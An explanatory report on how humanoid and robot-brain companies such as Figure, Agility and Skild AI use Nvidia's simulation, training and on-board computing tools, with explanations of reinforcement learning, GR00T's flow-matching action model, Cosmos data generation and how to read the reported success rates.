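# How humanoid and robot-brain companies use Nvidia's tools after GTC 2026

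## What Nvidia announced in March 2026 and what its robot tools do

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, also sells computers to robotics companies and publishes simulators, training software and ready-made AI models that they can download. Its users include makers of humanoids, which are robots shaped roughly like people, and developers of "robot brains", the software, usually a large neural network, that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement. Rev Lebaredian, the Nvidia vice president for simulation technology, described the firm as "the world's largest robotics company that doesn't build robots" in The Robot Report's *NVIDIA works with global robotics leaders to make physical AI a reality* (2026).

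On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, Nvidia (2026) issued a press release naming eleven companies as "building on the NVIDIA platform". Several, such as FANUC and KUKA, have sold factory robot arms for decades. Of the five younger companies, Figure and Agility in the United States and AGIBOT in China make humanoids, Skild AI is developing one robot brain for many kinds of machine, and World Labs makes models that generate 3D scenes.

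The release repeatedly mentions four products. Cosmos is a family of world models, which generate or predict how a scene looks and changes. Isaac Sim simulates robots, objects and sensors so that they behave approximately as real ones do. Isaac Lab is a framework for training robot controllers in many simulations at once. GR00T is a family of open models that control robots directly. The table shows which companies use which products, according to Nvidia, and includes two more robot-brain developers, FieldAI and Generalist AI, for comparison.

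| Company | Products | Purpose, according to Nvidia | Adopting GR00T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Cosmos, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Developing and validating humanoids | No mention |
| Agility | Cosmos, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Developing and validating humanoids | No mention |
| AGIBOT | Cosmos, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab | Developing and validating humanoids | Yes |
| Skild AI | Cosmos, Isaac simulation frameworks | Generating data; validating its robot brain in simulation | No mention |
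| FieldAI | Cosmos, Isaac simulation frameworks | Generating data; validating its robot brain in simulation | No mention |
| World Labs | Isaac Sim | Validating its generative world models | No mention |
| Generalist AI | Cosmos | Exploring the generation of synthetic data | No mention |

The entries for Figure, Agility and AGIBOT all come from one sentence, in which Nvidia lists ten humanoid makers and three products together. It is unclear from that sentence whether Figure uses all three products, or whether Agility uses Cosmos at all.

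Nvidia's announcement separately lists five adopters of GR00T, namely AGIBOT, Humanoid, LG Electronics, NEURA Robotics and Noble Machines. Figure and Skild AI are not among them, and both want their own models to do the job GR00T does. Unlike a simulator, which is used in development and does not ship with the robot, a model that moves the arms is part of the product. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, counts Figure's system, Helix, among the rivals to Nvidia's robot software.

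Nvidia had named three of the five companies as users of its robot tools before the March 2026 announcement. According to a May 2025 Nvidia release, available as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Powers Humanoid Robot Industry With Cloud-to-Robot Computing Platforms for Physical AI* (2025), Agility was training its humanoids in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, and Skild AI was using the same frameworks. An August release, available as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Opens Portals to World of Robotics With New Omniverse Libraries* (2025), added Figure to the list. In October 2025 Nvidia (2025) named all three as users of its "three-computer architecture", which has one computer for training a model, one for simulation, and one inside the robot.

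### How a robot learns a task

Most humanoid developers follow roughly the same steps, and Nvidia offers something for each one. Engineers collect examples of movement, train a neural network, test it in simulation and then load it onto a computer inside the robot. IT-Online, reporting on a reference robot that Nvidia presented in June 2026, gives a slightly longer list, starting with hardware assembly, and calls the process fragmented.

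The first difficulty is data. Language models can learn from existing text, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so developers record their own. They often do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while the system records camera images and joint movements. Isaac Lab 2.3, the version before the current one, supports this with a virtual-reality headset and sensor gloves, according to Nvidia's *Streamline Robot Learning with Whole-Body Control and Enhanced Teleoperation*. The method is slow because recording an hour of examples takes a person at least an hour. Nvidia therefore offers tools that generate examples. Isaac Sim renders artificial camera images in which the position of every object is known exactly, Cosmos generates further video, and a tool in Isaac Lab produces new collision-free ways of handling an object. "For robotics, compute is data,"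 Lebaredian told reporters, according to The Robot Report. That is a fair description of the problem, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in it because it sells the chips used for this computing.

Training comes next. Engineers call the network that chooses a robot's movements a policy, and they have two main ways to train one. In imitation learning the policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning it learns by trial and error against a numerical reward. For walking, the reward might add points for moving at the requested speed and subtract points for wasted energy, jerky motion or a fall. If the robot earns r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the second and so on, training tries to make the expected value of

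r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. The robot tries small random variations on what the policy proposes. When a variation earns more than expected, the training algorithm changes the network so that the same action becomes more likely in that situation, and when it earns less, the action becomes less likely. An untrained policy falls over at once. After enough attempts it walks.

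Training can take hundreds of millions of steps, so developers do it in simulation. Ten thousand falls would wreck a real humanoid, and it can't practice faster than real time. Isaac Lab is Nvidia's tool for this step, and it supports both kinds of learning. Developers can also start from a finished general model such as GR00T and train it further for one robot or task, which is called post-training.

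The next step is testing, which is Isaac Sim's main role. Nvidia's product page for Isaac Lab describes Isaac Sim as the full simulator, with realistic rendering, for producing synthetic data and for testing and validation, and Isaac Lab as a lighter layer on top of it for learning. Developers can run the robot's real software on a virtual body, or connect the robot's actual computer to the simulator, so that the computer receives simulated camera images and sends commands to simulated motors. According to Nvidia, Skild AI and FieldAI validate their policies in simulation. World Labs instead uses Isaac Sim to check the scenes it generates.

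The last step is to run the trained networks on the robot itself. A humanoid that is losing its balance can't wait for a reply from a distant data centre, so it needs a fast computer on board. Nvidia sells one, called Jetson Thor.

#### Two levels of control

A humanoid usually runs more than one network, and distinguishing them helps show which companies use which tools. The upper-level model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the box on the shelf", and works out where the hands should go. Engineers call it a vision-language-action model (VLA) if it outputs movements directly from those inputs. A newer design, the world action model, predicts both how the scene will change and the actions that change it. Both kinds of model are large and typically produce a new output a few times to a few dozen times a second.

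The layer below is the whole-body controller, a small, fast network that reads joint angles and body tilt and sends commands to the motors, often hundreds of times a second, so that the robot stays upright while its hands and torso follow their targets. If the arms reach forward with a heavy box, the controller has to lean the trunk back and shift the feet, but it does not recognize the box as an object.

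Developers tend to train the whole-body controller and the upper-level model differently. Balance suits reinforcement learning, because a program can score it automatically and a simulator can reproduce the physics of a walking body fairly well. Tidying a shelf is harder to score and depends on what things look like, so developers rely more on demonstrations. A company can therefore train its whole-body controller in Isaac Lab and still write every part of its upper-level model, which customers would call the robot's intelligence. Readers can't tell from the phrase "uses Nvidia" alone whether a company built that model itself.

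#### From simulation to the physical robot

No simulator is exact. Real floors are more or less slippery than simulated ones, motors respond late, cables pull on joints, and camera images blur. A policy trained in a single idealized simulation may exploit its quirks and fail outside it. Transferring a policy from simulation to a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer, and much of the engineering around Isaac Lab exists to make it work.

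The standard remedy is domain randomisation. Each simulated robot gets slightly different friction, weight, motor strength and sensor noise, so the policy has to learn movements that work across a range that engineers hope includes the real robot. Engineers can also test the policy in another simulator before risking any hardware. If it only works with one physics engine, it has probably learned that engine's errors. In Nvidia's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation*, engineers train a walking policy for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and validate it in a second simulator before they deploy it. According to Nvidia, the current version of Isaac Lab also has a packaging tool, LEAPP, which bundles a trained network with the information a real robot needs to run it.

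### Thousands of simulated robots at once

Isaac Lab's main attraction is speed. Older simulators ran a handful of robots at a time on a computer's main processor, then passed the results to a graphics processor (GPU) that trained the network. Copying data between the two processors took up much of the time. Isaac Lab runs both the simulation and the training on the GPU, which avoids this copying. The paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) presents it as the successor to Isaac Gym, the earlier Nvidia program that introduced this approach, with realistic camera images and richer physics added.

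During training, the GPU holds the state of, say, 4,096 identical robots as one table of numbers, with a row for each robot. At each step, the policy takes all the rows as input and returns 4,096 sets of motor commands. The physics engine then moves every robot forward by a fraction of a second, and a short program scores each one. Any robot that has fallen goes back to the start independently of the others. After a few dozen steps, the learning algorithm pools the experience from all the robots, updates their shared policy, and begins again. The robots don't interact. Each is a separate attempt at the same task, and domain randomisation needs the variety among them.

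Crawford (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Lab Hits 150K FPS for Robot Training at Scale*, relays Nvidia's figure of more than 150,000 frames a second for a robot arm opening a cabinet, across 4,096 parallel copies. Each copy runs at only about 37 frames a second, so the high total comes from running many copies at once. If each frame represents a sixtieth of a second of robot time, a common setting, the copies together gather about 42 minutes of practice every second and more than 100 days of practice every hour.

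*NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab as a single reinforcement learning pipeline. Isaac Sim simulates the physics, while Isaac Lab connects to existing learning libraries and provides a standard way to define tasks. Research groups have used the two together for teams of football-playing robots and for small wheeled vehicles that learn controlled drifting.

Training with cameras takes much more computation. A walking policy can work from a few dozen numbers about joints and tilt, but a policy that uses vision needs an image for every robot at every step. Isaac Lab reduces the load with tiled rendering, in which the GPU draws the views from many virtual cameras as one large image and then gives each robot's policy its own tile. For larger jobs, developers can spread training over several GPUs or a whole cluster, though they then have to pay for a good deal of hardware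 to run the free software.

### What Newton adds, and the road to Isaac Lab 3.0

Isaac Lab runs on a physics engine, a program that calculates forces, collisions and the next position of every object. Nvidia's long-standing engine is PhysX, but in Isaac Lab 3.0 developers can instead choose Newton, an open-source engine from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. The Linux Foundation manages Newton.

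Newton is meant for simulating contact-heavy work with the hands. Walking involves a few rigid feet and a floor, while plugging in a cable involves a flexible cable, a socket with little clearance and a hand with many joints touching both. In *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia blog post, Docca (2026) says that closer integration with Newton lets Isaac Lab model cables, cloth and complex jointed hands, and shows a virtual strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. Newton does this by combining several solvers, each a method for simulating one kind of object or material. One handles jointed rigid bodies, others handle cloth and soft objects or particles, and Disney's Kamino handles mechanisms whose links form a closed loop. Newton is also differentiable, which means it can calculate how a small change in an action would change the result, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has to discover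 this by trial and error.

Newton extends a capability that already existed in some form, since *Isaac Lab* says PhysX can simulate cloth and soft bodies. Nvidia's official documentation page *Physics Backends* still describes PhysX as the "historical default", with broad coverage of Isaac Lab's features, and lists only beta support for Kamino. A company that says it uses Isaac Lab may therefore never have used Newton.

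Nvidia released Isaac Lab 3.0 seven months after announcing it. Early access opened on 16 March 2026, together with version 1.0 of Newton. Nvidia's software catalogue lists a second beta dated 18 June, and by 17 September Nvidia had posted a release candidate, a near-final version for developers to test. General release came on 21 October at GTC Berlin, the company's European conference, according to *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the event. So for most of the time since March, a company "using Isaac Lab" in production was probably using an older version or had accepted unfinished software.

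In November, at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Nvidia compared Isaac Lab 3.0 running Newton with Isaac Lab 2.3 running PhysX. Docca reports that the newer setup had up to 2.5 times the training throughput, or simulated steps completed in a given time, on a benchmark in which a robot hand manipulates objects using camera images.

Both the framework and the engine changed between those runs, so the whole gain can't be attributed to Newton. An earlier comparison comes closer to isolating the engine's effect. According to Nvidia's account of Newton, the beta version ran in-hand manipulation up to 65% faster than PhysX. The same account lists Newton as up to 313 times faster at manipulation than MJX, a version of DeepMind's MuJoCo simulator, on a single desktop graphics card. The size of the speedup therefore depends heavily on which simulator Newton is compared with. Training a policy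 in less than half the time also doesn't in itself make it better at holding a strawberry, though it gives developers time for more attempts.

### Jetson Thor, the computer on board

Jetson Thor is the only item in this set that is built into every robot that relies on it. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists its computing power as up to 2,070 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), with 128 gigabytes of memory and a power limit of 130 watts. In a battery-powered robot, power use matters about as much as computing speed.

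The headline figure of 2,070 is a best case that assumes each number is stored in four bits and a fixed share of the network's values are zero, so the chip can skip them. Without those zeros, the figure halves to 1,035, according to Nvidia's specification table, and with eight-bit numbers it halves again to 517. A developer whose model loses accuracy under such compression will get much less than 2,070. The usefulness of the memory depends less on such assumptions. A model with ten billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, which leaves room for a second model and the camera data. Thor's GPU can also be split into sections, so that a task that must never be late, such as balance, keeps its own share of the chip while a slower model works on the shelf task.

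When Nvidia launched Jetson Thor in August 2025, it priced the developer kit, a complete board for engineers to experiment with, at $3,499. The T5000 module, which goes into production robots, cost $2,999 each for orders of 1,000. In July 2026 Nvidia raised prices across the Jetson range without explanation. Notebookcheck recorded new prices of $5,499 for the kit, $4,999 for the T5000 and $2,999 for the smaller T4000, which had cost $1,999. *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, Nvidia's own shop listing, gives the same price for the kit. A humanoid maker ordering 1,000 T5000 modules would now pay about $2 million more than a year earlier.

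Nvidia did not make clear in its March release which humanoids contain Jetson Thor. After the paragraphs on humanoid makers and GR00T, it wrote that "these systems" run on Jetson Thor, which could mean the robots, the models or both. The phrase is too vague to establish that Figure's or Agility's robots carry the chip.

### How much a name in a press release proves

Nvidia uses the phrase "building on" for very different relationships. FANUC, ABB Robotics, YASKAWA and KUKA are putting Jetson modules into their robot controllers and Nvidia's software libraries into the programs customers use to plan production lines. World Labs uses one simulator to check its own output. It also belongs to Inception, Nvidia's startup programme, which gives members technical advice and access to computing. Nvidia lists the medical company Medtronic at the top of the release among those "building on NVIDIA technology",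 but further down says only that Medtronic "is exploring" one of Nvidia's computers.

The verbs further down are more informative. In September 2025 Nvidia listed LG Electronics and NEURA Robotics as "evaluating" GR00T, and by March 2026 it listed both as "adopting" it. Nvidia seems to choose these words with some care. But the document is meant to show how many companies use Nvidia's products, and an uncorroborated mention by Nvidia is the weakest evidence that a company relies on a tool.

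A robot maker's own confirmation is stronger evidence, since the company has a reputation to protect and sometimes a reason to play down its suppliers. For example, the Munich firm Agile Robots announced that its Agile ONE SN humanoid, due in early 2027, uses GR00T and Jetson Thor, as Rojas reports. The statement confirms that the products are in the robot but doesn't show how well they work.

The best evidence is a technical account of what a company trained, which simulator it used, and how it transferred the result to the hardware. Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), a customer story about Agility, provides some of this information. It is also marketing, but it links Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to a specific part of Agility's robot, the network that controls its whole body. Outsiders can compare that account with what Agility's own engineers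 have written.

Even a full technical account may not show how much a company depends on a product. Isaac Lab's code is open source, under a licence that lets anyone modify it and sell what they make with it, and Nvidia recommends MuJoCo as a complement for quick prototypes. A company that trained its walking controller in Isaac Lab could train the next one elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild its virtual scenes and check the physics again. A company that designed its robot's torso, cooling and power supply around Jetson Thor would have to change the robot to use a different computer.

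## How GR00T and Cosmos work

A robot maker that adopts GR00T starts with a network that Nvidia has trained on thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, then has to post-train that network for its own robot and tasks. Developers use Cosmos to make extra training data, and Nvidia builds GR00T itself partly out of Cosmos models.

### GR00T N1.7, step by step

In April, Nvidia released GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with three billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Nvidia, 2026). It combines a vision-language model, which interprets the scene and the instruction, with an action model, which turns that interpretation into movement.

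Suppose a worker tells a humanoid at a packing bench to put the blue bottle in the box. The model receives colour images from the robot's cameras, the worker's instruction, and the robot's state (the position and speed of each joint and the position of its hands). It needs the state because the same picture requires different motor commands depending on whether the elbow is bent or straight.

The images and the sentence go to the vision-language part, a two-billion-parameter Cosmos model called Cosmos-Reason2-2B. It converts patches of the images and pieces of the sentence into lists of numbers called tokens, then relates the tokens to one another so that "blue bottle" is linked to the right patch. It also splits a long job into smaller ones, such as reaching, grasping and placing. It outputs more tokens that summarise what to do next but are not yet motor commands.

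The action part, a 32-layer network called a diffusion transformer, combines those tokens with the robot's state. It produces movements roughly as image generators produce pictures, by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in a few steps. The paper on the first GR00T, *GR00T N1* (2025), describes a version of this method called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε:

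x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture x and learns to predict a − ε, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. A working robot has no recorded movement, so the network starts with fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. If the elbow should turn by 10 degrees and the noise starts at −6, an accurate network predicts a change of +16. Each of four steps adds a quarter of that change, taking the value to −2, 2, 6 and then 10. Nvidia measures N1.7's speed with four such steps.

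Starting from random noise lets the model produce any one of several demonstrated movements. A simpler network that predicted one movement directly would tend to average them. If half the demonstrators reached around a carton from the left and half from the right, the average would go straight into the carton.

GR00T outputs a short sequence of movements, which Nvidia calls an action chunk. Each movement is relative, for example "turn the elbow two degrees further". A chunk of 16 movements at 30 a second would cover about half a second. Planning ahead like this makes motion smoother, but the robot is acting on a slightly old image. It can also jerk between chunks. For GR00T N1.6, the previous version, Azzolini, Bjorck, Blukis and colleagues reduced this with real-time chunking, which makes each new chunk continue from movements the robot has already committed to. They used it on the G1, a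 small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and on a pair of YAM robot arms.

### What the adopter has to add

If N1.7 does not already support a robot, the developer has to describe the robot in a file that lists which numbers stand for which joints and cameras. The developer also supplies demonstrations in the open LeRobot recording format. Nvidia's sample command post-trains the model on a single GPU for 2,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 64,000 examples in all. Each example is one moment in a recording, so about 36 minutes of recording at 30 frames a second contains that many. Computing is therefore a small part of the work, and the harder part is recording good demonstrations and finding out where the trained robot fails.

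Bear Robotics is one company doing this work. It is post-training GR00T for warehouse tasks, product returns and industrial jobs, according to Rojas.

Nvidia has made it easy for developers to stay with GR00T. To move from N1.6 to N1.7, they change the model name and keep their existing configuration. N1.7's licence permits commercial use. Nvidia calls the model ready for the factory floor, but labels it "early access" in the same announcement. The only supported hardware is Nvidia's own GPUs and Jetson computers.

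### Why Nvidia trains on video of people

Nvidia trained N1.6 on a few thousand hours of teleoperation, which is slow to record. For N1.7 it used 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, in more than 20 categories including manufacturing, retail, healthcare and the home. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists while a tracking system recorded their hands. Human and robot hands differ, but both approach a bottle from much the same angle and have to close around it before lifting it.

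When Nvidia's researchers then increased the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion more than doubled. Nvidia presents this as the first scaling law for robot dexterity, meaning a regular relationship between the amount of data and the model's performance.

That improvement takes a lot of video. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours means doubling the data a little more than four times. If each doubling raised the completion rate by the same proportion, the increase would be about a sixth each time. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give the starting rate either, so the rise could be from 10% to 21% or from 40% to 81%. The result still matters commercially because filming people is much cheaper than operating robots, and a company with enough money can buy a great deal of video.

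### From VLA to world action model

More video did not remove a weakness in the design. Azzolini and colleagues wrote about N1.6 that vision-language-action models still struggled to follow instructions across many tasks and to handle tasks unlike those in training. Labelling each sub-task in more detail helped, but not enough to make the models robust.

One explanation is that the vision-language part learned mainly from still images and text. Such a model can identify a bottle, but its training data contained little about how the bottle rolls when knocked. A world action model instead starts from a model that predicts video. To predict the next second of a clip accurately, a network has to represent how things fall, slide and bend. According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, this gives the robot model prior knowledge of physics and lets it adapt to new robots with fewer demonstrations.

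The difference is easy to write down. Let o stand for the camera images so far, l for the instruction, s for the robot's state, a for the coming actions and v for the coming images. A VLA learns the first of these distributions and a world action model the second:

p(a | o, l, s)

p(v, a | o, l, s)

Because a world action model predicts the coming images (v) as well as the actions, it can learn from more kinds of data. An ordinary video of a person stacking plates contains no joint measurements, so a network can't learn from it which robot actions to predict. A world action model can still learn from the video by predicting its later frames.

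Nvidia researchers showed that this could work on real robots with DreamZero, a model they published in February 2026. They trained a video generator with 14 billion parameters to output images and actions together. They reported that it did more than twice as well as leading VLAs on new tasks in new surroundings. They also gave the model 10 to 20 minutes of video, without action data, of other robots or people doing tasks it had not trained on, and its performance on those tasks rose by more than 42% in relative terms.

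Generating video is slow, however, and the team needed a series of optimisations to get DreamZero to seven predictions a second. The design also adds a way to fail, because if the model predicts the wrong future, its actions will fit that prediction.

### GR00T N2 and GR00T 2

At GTC in March, Nvidia previewed GR00T N2, a world action model based on DreamZero, and promised it by the end of 2026. In November, at the Conference on Robot Learning, it introduced a world action model called GR00T 2. It is unclear whether these are the same model. The timing and type both fit, but Docca doesn't mention N2 when introducing GR00T 2 on Nvidia's blog. Neither do 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, or Antipov (2026), in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*, who both describe the launch in detail.

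Another reason for caution is that Nvidia built GR00T 2 on Cosmos, whereas DreamZero starts from Wan, a video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GR00T 2 is probably the product previewed as N2, but Nvidia has not confirmed this, and results for one shouldn't be credited to the other.

At launch, developers could download some of the data but not the model. Nvidia had published 100,000 hours of first-person human video and planned to release the weights (the trained parameters), the code and the adaptation recipes in December, 易 reports. On 18 November there was still no licence, according to Maldonado (2026) in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*. On 1 December Nvidia included GR00T 2 in an announcement about its open models. Some open licences allow research only, so a company that plans to sell robots running GR00T 2 needs one that allows commercial use, as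 N1.7's does.

### What GR00T 2 learned from

Antipov gives the hours of each kind of training data:

| Type of data | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 402,730 | 92% |
| Demonstrations with hand-held grippers | 10,184 | 2% |
| Robot teleoperation | 23,500 | 5% |

The amount of human video is about 19 times what Nvidia used for N1.7. In the second type, a person does the task while holding a robot-style gripper, which records how the gripper should move without needing a robot. Antipov counts the 100,000 published hours in addition to the figures above, but Docca describes them as part of the training data.

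Nvidia again tested the effect of scale, this time by increasing the amount of human video. The model's score on 72 tasks with real robots rose from 50% to 70%, 易 reports. The score measures progress through a task, so a robot can earn partial credit without finishing.

### Reading the success rates

Nvidia's main test used 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. According to Docca, GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 at least once without task-specific demonstrations. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five.

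A reader could easily take the first result as 80% and conclude that one demonstration made the robot worse. The two measures count different things. "At least once" gives a task full credit for a single success, however many failures surround it, and it becomes easier to achieve with every extra attempt. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

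1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Its average success rate includes every failure, so it stays at about 20% no matter how many times the robot tries.

Both 易 and Antipov report a comparable figure of 40% without demonstrations, which makes the series 40%, 71% and 95%. The model's performance was also uneven. If the 40% figure comes from the same trials as the ten tasks with a success rate of zero, the model must have averaged 50% on the other 40. A buyer couldn't have put the untrained robot to work on any of those tasks without someone nearby.

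The improvement from so few examples is more impressive. The five demonstrations took less than three minutes of robot time, and post-training took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for desktop computers. As 易 points out, the robot first needs some general movement data so that the model can adapt to its body. The three-minute figure covers only adding a task after the model has adapted.

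Even a 95% success rate is low for a factory. At that rate, a robot that handles one item a minute would fail about three times an hour. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot finishes the whole job only about 60% of the time, unless something catches the errors.

In one experiment, Nvidia added a separate reasoning model to catch GR00T 2's mistakes. This supervisor planned the assembly of a toy, checked each stage and used GR00T 2 to carry out the movements. It could intervene when a part fell. With the supervisor, the robot completed 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each of three toys, compared with 71 to 84 when GR00T 2 ran alone. The supervisor eliminated most of the failures without improving the robot's dexterity. A company could add a similar supervisor to another robot model.

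Other tests measured how well robots learn tasks from human demonstrations. A robot with two five-fingered hands, which learned from these demonstrations alone, lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper in 65% of attempts. A YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after people had demonstrated the task with a hand-held gripper. These rates are too low for unattended work, but neither robot had any teleoperated examples of its task.

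Nvidia made a smaller version for humanoids, GR00T 2 Turbo, with two billion parameters. On a Unitree G1 with Jetson Thor, each prediction takes 124 milliseconds, which allows about eight a second, and a whole-body controller fills in the faster movements between them. The G1 cleared varied objects from a table with 93% success and handed out popcorn in all 48 trials, though the true failure rate for the popcorn task could still be as high as about 6%.

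All of these results come from Nvidia's own experiments. 易 and Antipov both caution that the results don't establish reliability in a working factory or an ordinary home.

### The March and November rankings

Public benchmarks allow some comparison with other companies' models. Nvidia quoted rankings for N2 in March and for GR00T 2 in November, but the two sets of rankings came mostly from different tests.

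| Benchmark | GR00T N2, March 2026 | GR00T 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces | First | Top three |
| RoboArena | First | Not mentioned |
| RoboCasa365 | Not mentioned | Top three |
| RoboLab | Not mentioned | Top three |
| RoboDojo | Not mentioned | Top three |

Only MolmoSpaces appears in both columns. GR00T 2 may still be first there, since Docca also mentions "multiple leaderboard wins". RoboArena's absence is unfortunate because it is the only one of the five benchmarks that uses physical robots. In RoboArena, independent laboratories run two models on the same task and judge them without knowing which is which. The other four benchmarks are simulations, so a high rank on them doesn't show how well a model works on a physical robot.

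The November ranking also covers only VLAs and world action models, so it leaves out general-purpose models, which have recently begun to control robots. 易 reports that in an October study by Nvidia, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks on a RoboLab benchmark and beat several specialised robot models. Anthropic measured 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo and said this was better than most specialised models. The specialised models' main advantage is speed. Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose an action, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo takes to make a prediction. That would be fast enough to plan the next stage of a job, but far too slow to catch a bottle as it tips over.

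### The first companies to try GR00T 2

Docca names three early users. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, is using GR00T 2 for automation in its server factories. Siemens, the German industrial group, is evaluating it for several industrial uses. Nexuni is testing it for handling laundry, which is hard for robots because cloth has no fixed shape.

Docca describes all three as trials and reports no results from any of them. Foxconn's is the easiest to connect to a published experiment, in which Nvidia had GR00T 2 install memory modules for its GB300 server hardware using a pair of Sharpa hands, each with 22 independently moving joints. The robot succeeded 85% of the time. Nvidia then applied reinforcement learning to three precise insertion tasks and raised their success rates to between 88% and 96%. A server contains many such parts, and a badly inserted one can be expensive,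 so Foxconn would need a considerably better rate or a reliable way to detect mistakes. Because Foxconn is a major manufacturer of Nvidia's servers, it is a demanding but not independent place to test the model.

A fourth company, MicroAGI, has post-trained GR00T 2 with reinforcement learning so that a YAM arm can swap Ethernet cables. It trains the policy in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton, which is useful here because it can simulate flexible cables.

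### Cosmos 3 and generated training data

Nvidia announced Cosmos 3 in March as the first model to combine generating artificial scenes, reasoning about what a camera shows, and simulating the results of actions, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*. Nvidia previously offered separate Cosmos models for generation and reasoning. For the packing bench, Cosmos 3 could produce a video of the bench in evening light, check whether the bottle is upright, and predict what the camera would show if the arm moved ten centimetres to the left.

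*Beyond VLAs* lists the training data as 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. The action samples, which record what a machine or person did to cause a change, therefore make up less than 1% of the items. Nvidia has also post-trained Cosmos 3 to control robot arms directly, with versions that predict actions and camera views together. This makes Cosmos hard to distinguish from GR00T, and GR00T 2 is itself built on Cosmos.

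At GTC Taipei in June, Nvidia released Cosmos 3 in two versions, the large Super and the faster Nano. A smaller Edge version for computers inside machines is to follow. Developers can download Cosmos 3 under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. Nvidia also formed a Cosmos Coalition, through which some companies that use Cosmos help build it. Members, including Skild AI, Generalist AI and Agile Robots, contribute models and data and in return use Nvidia's cloud computers for training.

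#### From a few recordings to many videos

A company might have 20 recordings of its robot putting a mug on a shelf, all from one kitchen. A policy trained only on these may fail when the counter is a different colour. The simplest use of Cosmos is to change how the recordings look. A model called Cosmos Transfer takes the outlines and depths in each video and redraws the scene with other materials and lighting, while the arm moves as before. Fifty new versions of each recording would give 1,000 videos, and each recording's joint measurements would still match its new versions. Rojas reports that Sereact, a German company whose software controls warehouse robots, uses Cosmos Transfer together with GR00T to train its system for handling goods.

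Those 1,000 videos still contain only 20 movements. A developer can add new ones with DreamGen, a method Nvidia published in 2025 and the basis of its ready-made GR00T-Dreams workflow. First, the developer post-trains a video model on the company's recordings so that it learns how this robot looks and moves. Given a still image and a new instruction, such as "pour the water from the mug", the model then generates a video of the robot carrying it out. The robot never made that movement, so there are no joint measurements, and a second network estimates the robot's actions from the changes between frames. Finally, the developer trains the policy on the generated videos and estimated actions. With teleoperation data from a single pick-and-place task, DreamGen enabled a humanoid to perform 22 new behaviours.

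Each step can introduce errors. A video model is trained to produce images that look right, but the physics in them can still be wrong. The mug might start to rise just before the fingers close, or a finger might pass through the handle for two frames. A robot trained on such clips may close its hand too late. The estimated actions can also be wrong, particularly when the hand hides the object. Force is even harder to estimate, because a light grip and a crushing one can look identical on camera. A redrawn video can also stop matching its label, for example if the instruction mentions a red mug and the new version shows a green one.

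Generated videos also don't fully make up for a narrow set of recordings. If the operator always picked up the mug by its handle, the new videos will tend to show that grip too, and the policy may fail when the handle faces the wall.

Developers can reduce these problems by discarding implausible clips, replaying the estimated actions in a physics simulator and keeping plenty of real recordings in the training data. A vision model can identify some of the implausible clips, but it may miss the generator's mistakes if the two learned from similar data. A more dependable check is to train one policy with the generated videos and another without them, then compare the two on a physical robot.

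## Agility: balance and movement trained in Isaac Sim

Agility is an Oregon company that grew out of a university robotics laboratory in 2015. It makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid that mostly moves plastic warehouse crates called totes. Agility's engineers have written publicly about how they train Digit in simulation, what went wrong on the physical robot and how they fixed it. They use Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to train one part of Digit's software, the whole-body controller, which keeps the robot upright while its arms work.

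### Reaching without falling over

A robot arm bolted to the floor is fairly easy to command. An engineer specifies the gripper's position and angle, and a long-established calculation gives the joint angles. A legged robot is harder because the physics changes every time a foot lands or lifts. According to Agility Robotics' August 2025 technical post, *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, many developers simplify the problem by assuming that both feet stay planted while the arms reach. A robot controlled this way can't take a step to reach a distant shelf or to recover from a bump.

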